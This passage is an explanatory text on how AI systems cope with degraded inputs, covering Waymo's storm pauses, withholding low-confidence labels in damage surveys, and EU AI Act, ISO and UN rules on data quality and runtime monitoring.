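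Waymo acted earlier the next time. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) reports that the company announced on a Sunday that it would pause service a second time, from 4 a.m. on Monday, 23 November, because severe storms and unusually high tides were forecast. Pausing in advance keeps cars out of floods, but it also cancels trips on streets that stay dry. It works only for weather that can be foreseen, so it doesn't help when mud splashes onto a sensor.

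### Withholding a label

A damage survey can leave out labels that the data can't support, either for a whole area, as the researchers did with Dekle Beach after Hurricane Helene, or building by building. Suppose a model labels 100 buildings and gets 20 wrong, and a monitor withholds the 25 labels it rates least reliable, 12 of which are wrong. The other 75 labels then contain 8 errors, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 11%. If an inspector needs two minutes per image, checking the 25 withheld buildings takes 50 minutes, which is feasible when the deadline is hours away.

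The figures depend on how well the monitor ranks the labels. If it picked 25 labels at random, it would remove about 5 errors and leave the error rate at 20%.

Emergency managers also need to be able to tell whether the system withheld a label or found no problem. Emergency workers in the 2024 hurricanes mostly ignored roads marked as clear, and they might well treat unmarked roads the same way. A separate "unknown" class, like the one Microsoft's laboratory used for buildings under cloud in Jamaica, prevents this confusion and shows which places the next drone flight should cover.

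### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for development data and for performance in use. Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Deliberately blurred training images help to make the data representative if the system will have to work with blurred images, even though they may appear to breach the rule about errors.

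Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults within it or in its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Detecting degradation would be an obvious part of such a plan, but neither article prescribes it.

Article 26 is the closest the Act comes to covering inference-time data. It requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to ensure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that the organisation controls that data. An organisation can control the resolution of the drone images it uploads, but not the fog in front of a car.

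These duties will apply only to high-risk systems. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The list includes software that sets priorities for sending out emergency services, so it could cover a damage map used to decide where crews go first. The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars, which are approved under separate EU legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds detailed rules on AI to that legislation.

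ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera cannot detect a pedestrian in glare. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test the system in known and unknown situations, and keep monitoring its safety after the sale. If the risk is too high, they can restrict where the system works or have it hand control to the driver.

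ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this kind of safety work to AI. Developers have to set safety requirements for their datasets, check the data for gaps against the conditions in which the car will drive, and plan safety measures for after release. Monitoring the live input is one possible measure under both standards, but neither requires it for every system. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

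UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated lane keeping systems to have strategies to detect conditions that shorten their sensors' range and to compensate for them, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. This duty to monitor conditions during the drive covers only this type of system, and it doesn't apply in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA usually intervenes only after problems appear on the road.
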